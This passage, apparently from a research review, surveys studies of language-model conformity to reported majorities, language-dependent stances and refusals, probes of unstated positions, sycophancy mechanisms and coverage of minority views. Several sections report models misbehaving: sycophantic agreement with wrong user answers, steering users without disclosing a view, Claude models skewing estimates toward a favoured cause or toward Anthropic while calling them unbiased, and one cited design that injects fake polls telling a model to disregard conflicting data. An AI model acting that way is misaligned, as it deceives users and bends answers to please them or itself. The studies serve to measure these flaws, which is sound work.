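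On a contested political issue, the calculation applies only to the factual parts. A poll showing that 80% of people support a carbon tax is good evidence of public opinion. It is much weaker evidence that the tax would reduce emissions, since many of them have read the same newspapers or follow the same party, and it does not determine whether the costs would be fair. An assistant should use the poll if the user asks what the public thinks, but the poll gives it less reason to change its own assessment of the tax.

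### Conformity in recent frontier models

The early experiments used models that are now old. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. It asked each question 100 times in every condition. A model's answers to the same question can vary, so the proportion of each answer can reveal a change that a single answer would miss.

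The task was to fill the gap in each of ten sentences. In one, a forest's destruction goes ahead despite protests, and the model must supply an adjective for "destruction". GPT-6 Luna's most frequent choice was "relentless". Rajasekaran and Vasileiou counted a word as preferred if the model wrote it in at least 5 of 100 attempts. They then had another model generate words the tested model had never written. These were near, medium or far from its most frequent word, depending on how much they changed the sentence's meaning.

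Next came multiple-choice questions that offered a pair of these words and two fillers with distant meanings. The model answered each question 100 times alone. It then answered 100 times after seeing the choices of one, two, five or ten other participants, who all picked whichever word of the pair the model had chosen less often alone. The conformity shift is

Δₙ = sₙ − s₀,

where s₀ is the share of answers in which the model picks that word alone, and sₙ is the share after it sees n participants pick it. If the share rises from 20% to 60%, for instance, the shift is 40 percentage points.

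The table shows the results for pairs that included the model's favourite word. A question counts as showing an increase if the change was statistically significant for at least one group size.

| Word chosen by the group | Mean shift with ten participants | Questions showing an increase |
|---|---|---|
| Another preferred word | 49 points | 31 of 36 |
| Unused word, near in meaning | 30 points | 38 of 60 |
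| Unused word, medium distance | 24 points | 28 of 60 |
| Unused word, far in meaning | 0 points | 0 of 60 |

A single participant who preferred another word shifted the models 22 points towards it. On average, the shift grew as the number of participants rose to five, then changed by less than 3 points between five and ten. Conformity among Asch's students also stopped increasing as the majority grew, but at about three people.

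All six models conformed. With ten participants, the shift towards another preferred word ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models chose one of the fillers in only 583 of 197,976 answers, so they were not simply confused by the longer prompt.

The difference between near and medium words is less certain than it appears in the table. It was not statistically significant when Rajasekaran and Vasileiou compared the two within the same model and sentence. None of the models shifted towards distant words.

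Rajasekaran and Vasileiou associate preferred words with informational influence and unused words with normative influence, though they do not mean that the models feel social pressure. These labels are doubtful because a model that never writes a word in 100 attempts may still recognise it as a good choice when someone suggests it, which would be informational influence. The smaller shift towards unused words therefore does not show that normative influence is weaker.

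The task also limits how far the results apply to other questions, because two words can fit a sentence equally well, and accepting the group's choice then does not make a model's answer worse. If political questions work the same way, a reported majority would mostly influence a model's choice among positions it already treats as plausible, and would do little to move it towards positions it treats as absurd. Nobody has tested this with the same method. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also suggest that someone could move a model a long way through a series of small, plausible steps, but their experiment did not test this.

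### The identity of the majority

The influence of a reported majority can depend on who belongs to it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on questions with one correct answer, showing them the same wrong answer from seven participants. When the participants had no group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time on average. Llama 3.2 3B did so 40.8% of the time. The other eleven averaged about 11%, and none exceeded 16.9%.

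The researchers then told each model that it belonged to a group and labelled the participants as members of the same group or a different one. The groups were AI systems and humans, different families of models, or simply "Blue" and "Green". In some versions, an extra participant gave the correct answer. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, averaged over the three kinds of group.

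| Wrong majority belongs to | No ally | Correct ally from the model's group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The effect of the colour labels is the clearest evidence of an error in reasoning. Conformity fell from 13.3% to 4.2% when the majority had the other colour, although the colours carried no information about who was likely to be right. The models made fewer mistakes as a result, but only because the majority happened to be wrong.

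Allies did not have the effect they had in Asch's experiments. An ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group, a correct answer from the other group made the model more likely to answer incorrectly. The mixed labels may have drawn more attention to the division between the groups, but the experiment does not establish the reason.

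The comparison between human and AI majorities is the most relevant one for an assistant that learns what the public thinks. The models followed a wrong majority of humans 11.8% of the time and a wrong majority of AI systems 17.4% of the time. The rate for humans was not significantly different from the 13.3% for unlabelled participants. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models may already treat unlabelled participants as human.

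Asking the models to reason in writing before answering reduced conformity to an unlabelled majority from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group identity. Experiments that require an immediate answer may therefore overestimate how much a model would conform when it can reason first.

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, looked for normative influence with a question that has no correct answer. They told each of six models that it was attending a meeting of 20 people who would vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. They gave each model a private preference for one fruit, and the model then learned that the colleagues it had asked preferred the other.

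Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was named than when it was secret. Five conformed more when the vote would count in a performance review, and four did when the colleagues would keep working together. Naming the ballot did not by itself change GPT-5.1's conformity, but mentioning a performance review raised it substantially. Five models also conformed more when the colleagues had relevant information from inspecting the room where the fruit would go.

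The model has the same information about the fruit whether the ballot is secret or named, so informational influence cannot easily explain why the votes differ. Role-play can explain it, because the prompt describes an employee with colleagues and a reputation, and a model predicting how such a person would vote would produce the same results. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that this kind of conformity is not yet a social norm, and proposes testing models in groups whose other members can actually reward or punish disagreement. Ordinary conversations with an assistant involve no ballot or performance review, so these results do not show how much normative influence affects the answers users receive.

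The effect of training on conformity varies. Zhu and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions conformed less than their base versions. The difference was clear in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 and slight in the other two. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) found the opposite for a later stage of training. In 12 of 13 comparisons, misleading cues in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, had more influence after the final round of reinforcement learning. However, a suggested answer does not tell the model what most people think, so the two studies may have measured different tendencies.

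### Questions of fact and questions of opinion

Models often appear more likely to change their answers to opinion questions than to factual ones. In the first experiment in *Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025), a model answered a multiple-choice question and then saw that one other participant had chosen the answer the model considered second most likely. Models changed their answers to 61% and 69% of the questions in two collections of opinion surveys, compared with 51% and 58% in two collections of difficult science and general knowledge questions.

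Uncertainty could explain much of this. Models changed 9% of their answers to an easier set of science questions and 16% of their answers to questions about everyday social situations, which Cho and colleagues class as opinion questions. Both rates are far below those for the difficult factual questions. Models were most likely to change an answer when they gave it a low probability and the other participant's answer a high one. On survey questions, models may give several answers almost equal probability.

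When there were several participants, models were also more likely to change their answer if the prompt presented those who disagreed with them before those who agreed. When the prompt gave the number or percentage on each side, models often changed their answer if most participants disagreed with them and seldom did if most agreed. This difference was less clear when the prompt listed individual answers. Published polls usually give percentages, so models may be especially likely to follow the majorities they report.

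In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) found that claims about majority opinion swayed models more on preferences than on facts. They used five models as LLM judges and inserted false statements that most people favoured the wrong answer. In four sets of questions about which of two responses is better, the judges' average agreement with the correct labels fell by 17 to 38 percentage points. In four sets of factual questions, average accuracy fell by no more than 4 points.

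The preference questions had two options and the factual questions had ten, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of subject matter. Average accuracy also does not show how many answers changed. On chemistry questions, it stayed at 50% although the judges changed 41% of their answers. Some of those changes were probably random, because the models do not always give the same answer twice.

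Two of the five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not protect a judge from majority pressure. DeepSeek-R1's agreement with the labels fell from 73% to 37% on one set of preferences, but agreement fell further on all four sets for DeepSeek-V3, the comparable model without this reasoning. GPT-4o, also not a reasoning model, had the smallest drops, between 4 and 11 points. Reasoning seems to have helped within the DeepSeek family, but differences between developers' models mattered at least as much.

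These results matter beyond the experiments because developers use LLM judges to train and evaluate other models. A judge decides which of two responses people would prefer, and a true statement about what most people prefer is relevant evidence for that decision. So the results do not establish that an assistant would change its position on abortion or immigration after reading a poll.

### Polls and percentages on contested issues

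Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, ran a test closer to a poll on a political issue. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash yes-or-no questions about green energy, mandatory vaccination and responsible AI. Each prompt gave the model an invented previous answer and told it what percentage of its ten peers had answered the opposite. The researchers varied that percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and repeated every combination 30 times.

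The model usually kept its assigned answer when few peers disagreed, then switched abruptly as disagreement grew. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed. GPT-4o mini, which the researchers tested on some of the green energy questions, switched when only a minority disagreed, so it cannot have been conforming to the majority. It may have treated any disagreement, or the request for a "final answer", as a hint that its previous answer was wrong.

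The threshold also depended on whether the assigned answer was yes or no. On questions about values, Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to keep a yes despite opposition but easily gave up a no. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert describe this as an asymmetry in persuasion. A simpler explanation is that the model would have said yes without an assigned answer. For example, a model assigned "no" on whether it values the benefits of green energy for society may need little pressure to return to its usual answer. An experiment that let the model choose its starting position would avoid this problem.

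*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes invented polls that could be inserted when a model writes a consensus statement from people's opinions. One says that 80% of people support a proposal and attributes the figure to the polling company YouGov. One of the inserted passages also says that it is unnecessary to keep considering earlier opinions, and another says that the model should disregard conflicting data. A model that leaves out opponents' views after reading such a passage may be following an instruction rather than conforming to the majority.

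Evidence about how assistants respond to society-wide majorities is very thin. One design uses ten imaginary peers rather than a national public, and the other uses a poll with instructions to ignore the minority, which an ordinary poll wouldn't include. Neither varies the user's opinion separately from the majority's. It remains unclear whether a current assistant would side with the user or the public if a user asked whether a policy they supported was a good idea and a credible poll showed that most people opposed it.

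### Language and country as signs of a majority

Users seldom give an assistant poll results, but it can always detect the language they are writing in. If it associates Polish with Polish public opinion, for example, it could follow the majority view in Poland even when nobody has mentioned that view.

Durmus and colleagues tested an early form of this idea in 2023 with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions. By default, their model's answers were closest to public opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking the model to consider a particular country's perspective worked as a majority cue, moving its answers towards that country's, sometimes in a stereotyped way. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably make the answers most similar to those of its speakers.

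In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) measured how language affects longer texts. They had 11 models write about 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, they requested ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral. They then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides.

Differences related to language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in this neutral point, and differences related to the model for only 12%. The models also shifted in similar ways. The average of ten models predicted the pattern of the eleventh with a mean correlation of 0.61. But no language had a consistent political lean, because the direction changed from topic to topic.

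Amayuelas and colleagues found no support for the idea that the models were adapting to national opinion. The shifts did not match the cultural values associated with the languages, or a division of the world into civilisations, any better than chance. Neither comparison checks the texts against polls on the 14 topics, so the shifts could still partly match national majorities. All the models also received the same translated phrases, so a slightly slanted translation would have affected them all in the same direction.

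The systematic variation was small. About 88% of the variation occurred among passages by the same model in the same language on the same topic, mostly because the prompts were worded differently. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) likewise found that changing the language shifted models' positions on a political compass but usually preserved the differences between political personas. It treats language as a factor that affects measurement, not as proof that models adapt to a culture.

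Other studies found smaller effects, at least in some models. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) compared six models in five languages and found no general difference between languages in the models' overall left-right stance. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models how they would vote on Swiss ballot questions in the country's four national languages, whose regions sometimes vote differently. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude on 93.8%, so neither could have adapted its answers to regional majorities often.

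Mistral did so on only 50% of the votes. It answered yes to 17% of the questions in German and 82% in Romansh, a language with few speakers. It refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on only about 28 answers. A difference this large more likely reflects unreliable performance in Romansh than knowledge of how its speakers vote.

Training data may also explain why the language of a prompt affects the answer. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model relies more on the evidence and framing common in its training text in that language. The answer could then resemble the local majority view even if the model infers nothing about the user. It could equally resemble the view of whoever publishes most in that language, which may be a government.

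### Refusals that depend on language

Language can also affect whether a model answers. In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) questions in three languages about Russian, Ukrainian and American politics. Bard consistently refused to answer Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin, even when the information was available through Google Search. Its refusals generally matched censorship guidelines that came from the Russian authorities, according to leaked data from the Russian company Yandex.

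The chatbots' refusals gave users who asked in Russian less information, which resembles the silence in Noelle-Neumann's theory more closely than a change of stance does. But the refusals followed what a government wanted people not to discuss, which can differ from what most Russian speakers believe. Urman and Makhortykh connect the refusals to the chatbots' safeguards, so a developer's rules may have caused them without any estimate of public opinion.

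Similar results exist for Chinese. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found that models gave more opinionated answers to prompts in Traditional Chinese characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, than to prompts in the Simplified characters used in mainland China. The script could indicate the audience, and it could also lead the model to draw on different training text, since censorship affects what people publish on the mainland.

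A model may fail to answer a political question because it handles the language poorly. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) counted refusals together with errors and irrelevant replies. These were rarest in English, at 0.3 to 1.8% of responses, and high in Persian for every model. The researchers suspect that the models had less training data in Persian. A high refusal rate in one language is therefore weak evidence of political caution unless the model answers uncontroversial questions in that language normally.

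The language of a prompt can affect whether a model makes false claims, as well as whether it refuses to answer. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) describes a test of six models with seven questions about Russia's war against Ukraine. Euronews (2026) reported that DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 29% of its answers in Russian, while its answers in English and Ukrainian were mostly accurate. With seven questions, 29% is two answers, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in general.

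The country a question is about may matter as much as its language. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that leading models from five developers were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about online content, notes that this reinforces the restrictions whether or not developers intended it. Here too, the official position and the majority view are hard to separate, because people in such countries may hide their opinions from pollsters. Researchers could partly separate the two by asking about issues on which reliable surveys show that most citizens disagree with their government. An assistant that followed the majority would side with the citizens, while one shaped by censorship would side with the government or refuse to answer.

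## Whether a model holds a view that it does not state

A person who keeps quiet because they think most people disagree still has an opinion, and someone who falsifies a preference has a real preference that differs from the one they state. The experiments described so far measured only what models wrote. If a model has no view of its own, it hides nothing when it changes its answer to suit the user or the majority, so it is not comparable to a silenced person.

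A model's unstated view might be the side it picks when it has to choose, an answer that stays the same however people ask, or a position that researchers can read from the model's internal activity.

A forced choice is the easiest of these to obtain, but it may create the position it is meant to reveal. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) reports a proposition that a Mistral model always agreed with in multiple choice and always disagreed with in free text. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) lets models decline to answer rather than offering a middle option such as "maybe", which can mean several things. Multiple-choice and free-text answers do agree to some extent. In the seven open-weight models that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested, matched answers fell on the same side of the political scale 70.6% of the time.

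### Six models on contested questions

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, first established which side a model picks and then measured how much that side influenced its advice. They used 220 questions with no correct answer: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software engineering, and 20 on how far people should rely on AI. Each model received every question in four framings, always in a new conversation:

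- Forced choice: the model has to come down on one side. Its answers over six attempts determine what counts as its own side.
- Advocacy: the user asks for the strongest argument for a given side.
- Hypothetical: the user says that someone has asked them the question, leans towards one side and wants help thinking it through.
- Advice: the user also leans towards one side, but now has to make the decision themselves.

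Two LLM judges scored each reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score favours the model's own side. Let s₊ be the score when the user leans towards the model's side and s₋ the score when the user leans against it. Pradhan and colleagues then calculate

own influence: m = (s₊ + s₋) ÷ 2

ask influence: d = (s₊ − s₋) ÷ 2.

If a model scores +3 with a user who shares its side and −1 with a user who does not, its own influence (m) is 1 and its ask influence (d) is 2. A model that always backs the user as strongly as possible has m = 0 and d = 4, while one that always backs its own side that strongly has m = 4 and d = 0.

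In the advocacy framing, all six models argued for either side at nearly full strength, with an average ask influence of 3.87 and almost no own influence. They differed much more when the user wanted help thinking. The table shows the results for the policy questions in the hypothetical framing.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Strength of forced choice (0 to 4) | Replies with no verdict |
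|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Terra mostly followed the user. On average, the user's view affected Grok's answers about as much as Grok's own side did. Its two scores imply an average of +2.9 for users who shared its side and +0.1, almost neutral, for users who did not. Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user, but this is true only of some questions, such as large-scale cancellation of student debt, which Grok rejected whichever way the user leaned.

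Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse usually reached no verdict in this framing. When they had to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. Sonnet therefore had little to withhold, but Muse had clear preferences and still stated a view of its own in none of its 282 scored policy replies.

Of the six models, Muse most resembles a person who keeps an opinion private, but two details weaken the comparison. Muse was just as silent with users who shared its view, whereas people in a spiral of silence speak up when they think others agree. The users also asked for help with their own thinking, not for Muse's opinion. A general policy of not giving opinions would explain this behaviour even if Muse did not respond to the opinion climate.

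The models also pushed their own side least on policy questions. All six pushed it more than four times as hard on the moral questions as on policy.

### Steering users without telling them

A model can also move users towards a position that it does not disclose. In the hypothetical framing, the models' replies were one-sidedly critical of the user's position 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's side and 16% when the user leaned towards it. Of all the critical replies, 85% did not present any view as the model's own. Sonnet presented a view as its own in 42% of its critical replies, and no other model did so in more than 9%.

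The 85% overstates how much of this steering is hidden. Grok gave a verdict in nearly every reply but rarely presented it as its own opinion, so these replies count as undisclosed. A user who supports cancelling student debt can see that Grok disagrees when it says governments should not do so, even without the words "I think". One-sided criticism may also be good advice if one side has stronger arguments. Pradhan and colleagues take no position on how much a model should push back and object mainly to the lack of disclosure.

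The problem is clearer when the user wants an accurate estimate. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user said they would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number and to a bad cause if it was not, or the reverse. Most models' estimates shifted towards whichever side helped the good cause. Claude models often revised their estimate until it was on that side, while describing it in their reasoning as unbiased. Qwen and Gemini models acknowledged the influence more openly.

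In a more realistic test, a user who was considering an investment asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude models gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic, Claude's developer, than when it was in OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias towards their own developer. Betley and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, because they developed the tests mainly on Claude models and a model with a smaller bias may have weaker preferences about the outcome. The results do show that an answer can be biased without following either the user or the majority, so an experiment on conformity needs to measure the model's own leanings too.

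### Reading a position from inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. To build a linear probe, researchers record the activations for many prompts and fit a weighted sum of them that predicts a property of the prompt. If the probe also works on new prompts, the activations contain information about that property, though the model may not use that information.

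Researchers use activation steering to test whether information in a model's activations can affect its output. They change the activations in a chosen direction while the model is writing and check whether the text changes.

Pradhan and colleagues could examine activations only in the three open-weight models. They trained probes on these activations to predict whether the user's lean matched the side the model had picked in the forced choice. On the policy questions, the probe for Ministral was right 88% of the time, compared with a baseline of 53%. Ministral's activations therefore distinguished users who shared its side from users who did not, even though its replies largely agreed with both and followed users more closely than any other model's did.

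Probes need careful controls because they take so many numbers as input. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports that probes on political prompts can reach 100% accuracy even when the labels are random. Those random-label probes fall to chance when tested on a category that was not in the training data. Pradhan and colleagues' probes pass a similar test. They worked on questions that were not in their training data, and probes trained on four of the subject areas also worked on the fifth.

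Pradhan and colleagues steered the models using the average difference between activations when the user shared the model's side and when the user did not. Steering against the model's side reversed the advice from Qwen, whose average score went from +1.29 to −1.76, and from Ministral, but barely changed Muse's. Steering equally hard in a random direction had little effect. With the same steering, all the models still argued the requested side in the advocacy framing, so the information seems to affect advice but not advocacy.

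This shows that the direction can change the advice, but not that the models normally depend on it. The push was three times the natural difference, and about half of Ministral's replies were garbled. With a push half as strong, 96% of its replies were usable and the advice shifted the same way. When the researchers deleted the direction, the advice did not change. They suggest that the model also stores the information elsewhere, which is plausible but leaves the direction's usual role uncertain.

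### Is a readable position a belief?

Pradhan and colleagues define a model's position in their study as its forced choice, "not a belief". Philosophers set a higher standard for belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that people can learn something from information stored in a model even if the model doesn't know or believe it.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes that an internal representation is a better candidate for a belief if it is accurate, coheres with the model's other representations, works the same way across subjects and affects what the model does. The steering results partly meet the last criterion. The evidence on consistency across subjects is mixed, because the probes worked in new areas but the directions differed between areas. Pradhan and colleagues did not test coherence, and accuracy does not apply when a question has no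 correct answer.

The probe might also be reading something other than the model's own view, such as the general character that training gives an assistant, which Pradhan and colleagues mention. Or the activations might reflect which position is more common or respectable in the training text, in which case the model's "own side" would itself be a perceived majority. The study cannot rule this out because it did not compare the forced choices with opinion polls. Questions on which a model picks the less popular side would help to separate the model's own view from the popular one.

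The evidence of a gap between a model's statements and its internal representations is better for factual questions. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who accepted some claims now known to be false. They used a truth probe to score the models' activations on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. Even after they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer in character, its scores for these outdated claims rose by only 0.05. They caution that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

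### Where a user's opinion takes effect

If a model works out an answer and then suppresses it to please the user, the original answer should be visible somewhere in the network. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for it in seven small models answering multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When told that the user believed a particular wrong answer, the models gave that answer 63.7% of the time on average. This rate differed by at most 4.4 percentage points for any model between users who claimed to be beginners and those who claimed to be experts.

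The researchers then estimated which answer the model would give if processing stopped at each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the user's answer became dominant at around layer 19. The model developed a strong preference for the correct answer only when the prompt contained no opinion, so it does not seem to have reached the correct answer and then withheld it when the user gave an opinion.

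Wang and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts with and without a user's opinion. Using activations from the prompt without an opinion reduced the model's agreement with the user. The reverse swap made the model give the wrong answer 47% of the time, even though no user had suggested that answer in the prompt. But they made the swap at layer 32, just before the output, so the results are weak evidence of where the opinion first has an effect.

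Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, located the effect of the user's opinion at an earlier point in the same model. At around layer 12, information about the opinion reached the position where the model writes its answer, and the model began to retrieve an answer only at layer 17. Disabling a few of the components that carried the opinion removed most of the sycophancy and hardly affected accuracy on ordinary questions. The opinion therefore seems to bias the model's search for an answer more than it replaces an answer already found.

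*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examines 12 open-weight models and reaches a different conclusion. In these models, many of the components that respond to false statements also respond when a user states a false belief. Disabling the shared components in the small model Gemma 2 2B raised its agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its factual accuracy stayed about the same. This suggests that the model had detected the errors and that detecting them had made it less likely to agree.

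The two findings are compatible, since a model could detect that a statement is wrong without retrieving the right answer. However, neither necessarily applies to political opinions. When Pandey tested agreement on contested claims, the models used some of the same components but represented the information in an almost unrelated direction, and disabling those components had small and inconsistent effects.

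### Does the answer change in private?

People can reveal their private opinions by speaking more freely when others can't hear them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a comparable test on two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra). A user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, and the researchers told the model either that the user would see its reply or that only an independent grader would. The suggestion shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions, although separate checks showed that the models understood who would see the reply.

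The models were also more likely to adopt a wrong answer from an expert or a textbook than from the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models treat the user's belief as evidence and give it too much weight. This explanation is closer to informational than to normative influence, and it implies that the model has no separate private answer. But training could also have made agreement a habit that does not depend on who is reading. In both conditions, the researchers told the models that only factual correctness would affect their score, which may have removed a reason to please the user.

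The same method could test for silencing on contested questions if researchers also told the model what most people think. A silenced model would state its position to a private reader whether or not the position was popular, but withhold it from a public audience only when most people disagreed.

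## Minority positions that answers omit, soften or refuse to discuss

An assistant can leave other people's opinions out of an answer whether or not it has an opinion of its own. In an invented example, a survey finds five positions on what a city should do about traffic in its centre.

| Position | Share of residents |
|---|---|
| Charge every driver who enters | 40% |
| Charge nobody | 35% |
| Charge only the most polluting vehicles | 12% |
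| Charge drivers, but exempt people on low incomes | 8% |
| Ban private cars | 5% |

An answer about this city's traffic could omit the proposed ban on private cars or soften it to a wish for "fewer cars". It could also state the ban accurately, but only after caveats about cost and practicality that it does not apply to the other positions.

The assistant could also abstain. It could explain all five positions and decline to choose, or it could say that it does not discuss local politics, in which case the user learns about none of them.

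### Coverage and validity

Researchers can measure omissions by comparing the positions in an answer with the positions that people hold. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give two formulas for this. If H is the set of positions that people hold or regard as defensible, and M is the set of positions in the model's answer, then

coverage = |M ∩ H| ÷ |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| ÷ |M|.

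The vertical bars stand for the number of positions in a set, and M ∩ H contains the positions that appear in both sets.

An answer that presents only the two most common positions on traffic has a coverage of 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, although 75% of residents hold one of them. An answer that presents only the other three has a coverage of 0.6, although only 25% of residents hold one of those. If researchers weight each position by the share of people who hold it, the scores become 0.75 and 0.25. The unweighted score is better for detecting missing rare positions, while the weighted score measures the share of people whose position appears in the answer.

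Validity matters because a model could raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate, including ones that nobody holds. If an answer presents the two common positions and adds a charge on pedestrians, which no resident supports, its coverage stays at 0.4 but its validity falls from 1 to 0.67.

Measures of overall similarity to public opinion can miss the omission of a minority answer. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 70%, 20% and 10% of a group choose three different answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The prediction is wrong about only 10% of the group, but it leaves out the third answer entirely.

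The formulas are simple but hard to apply to real text, because someone has to decide whether two sentences express the same position. Researchers often leave this to an LLM judge. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from structured online debates and Reddit discussions, found that models tend to overestimate how many viewpoints a text contains, and that they misclassify concessions, in which a writer grants a point to the other side before rejecting its conclusion. A judge with this weakness could easily misread a position that an answer mentions only to dismiss.

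### How much of the range answers cover

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, avoided much of this problem by asking people whether an answer represented their own view. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, is named after the Overton window, the range of positions considered reasonable in public debate. They recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were about political issues such as gun control and tariffs, and 45 were about values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

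Each participant answered three questions in their own words, then rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 on how well each represented their perspective. Participants also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers treated each cluster of people who voted alike as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if that cluster rated its answer at least 4 on average. People may give a low rating because an answer omits their view or because it softens it, and this method can't distinguish the two.

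Adjusted for question difficulty, the models' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score only to 0.69. Scores were lower on the political questions (0.22 to 0.36) than on the others (0.37 to 0.49). On gun control, seven of the eight models covered none of the six viewpoints. The eighth, OpenAI's o4-mini, covered two, which 66% of the participants held.

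Low coverage does not necessarily mean that models favour the majority. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues weighted each viewpoint by the number of people who held it, the average score was 0.48. An answer that represented only the largest cluster on every question would have scored 0.52. Seven of the eight models scored lower than this, so they must often have failed to represent the most common view. On carbon emissions, for example, o4-mini represented only the view in favour of regulation, which 80% of participants held, while Llama 4 Maverick represented only a view that gave more weight to the economy, which 5% held.

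Larger clusters tended to give the answers higher ratings, but the correlation between a cluster's size and its average rating was weak (r = 0.25) and similar in all eight models. Size therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in ratings. This is the study's most direct comparison of common and rare views, and it shows only a slight disadvantage for the rare ones.

Many of the clusters were tiny, however, which makes both this comparison and the coverage scores harder to interpret. About 60 people answered each question. On the question about gay conversion therapy, some models covered two of the 13 clusters and represented 82% of the participants, so the other 11 clusters contained roughly one person each. In clusters that small, a single person's rating decides whether a model has covered the viewpoint, and this noise can hide a stronger relationship between popularity and representation.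 A coverage score of 0.4 also does not show that an answer left out 60% of the main positions in a debate, because a cluster may be only one person, and some clusters probably differed only in detail. Participants approved of 49% of the statements from outside their own cluster.

Politically neutral answers do not necessarily cover many viewpoints. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their results with an earlier study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in which people judged whether models' answers leaned towards Democrats or Republicans. Across the seven models and 15 questions that the studies shared, the models judged more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (r = −0.41). An answer can seem neutral because it takes a vague position in the centre and mentions little else, while an answer that explains several positions may seem slanted to some readers. But with only seven models, a correlation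 of this size could easily arise by chance, so it does not establish that developers must trade neutrality against coverage.

The researchers later scored three models from 2025 on the political questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict participants' ratings. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of the 11 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 0.10, so small differences between models mean little. Still, the scores show no sign that coverage was improving.

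### Whether coverage falls when the user reveals a belief

OvertonBench gave everyone the same answers, so it could not show whether an assistant leaves out different positions for different users. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method called PluralEval.

The researchers first built a dataset, WildSCOPE, from about 1,200 Reddit threads. The threads came from one forum about economics, one about politics, and one where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers split the comments into single opinions, grouped those that expressed the same view, and summarised each group. They used these summaries as the set of positions people hold.

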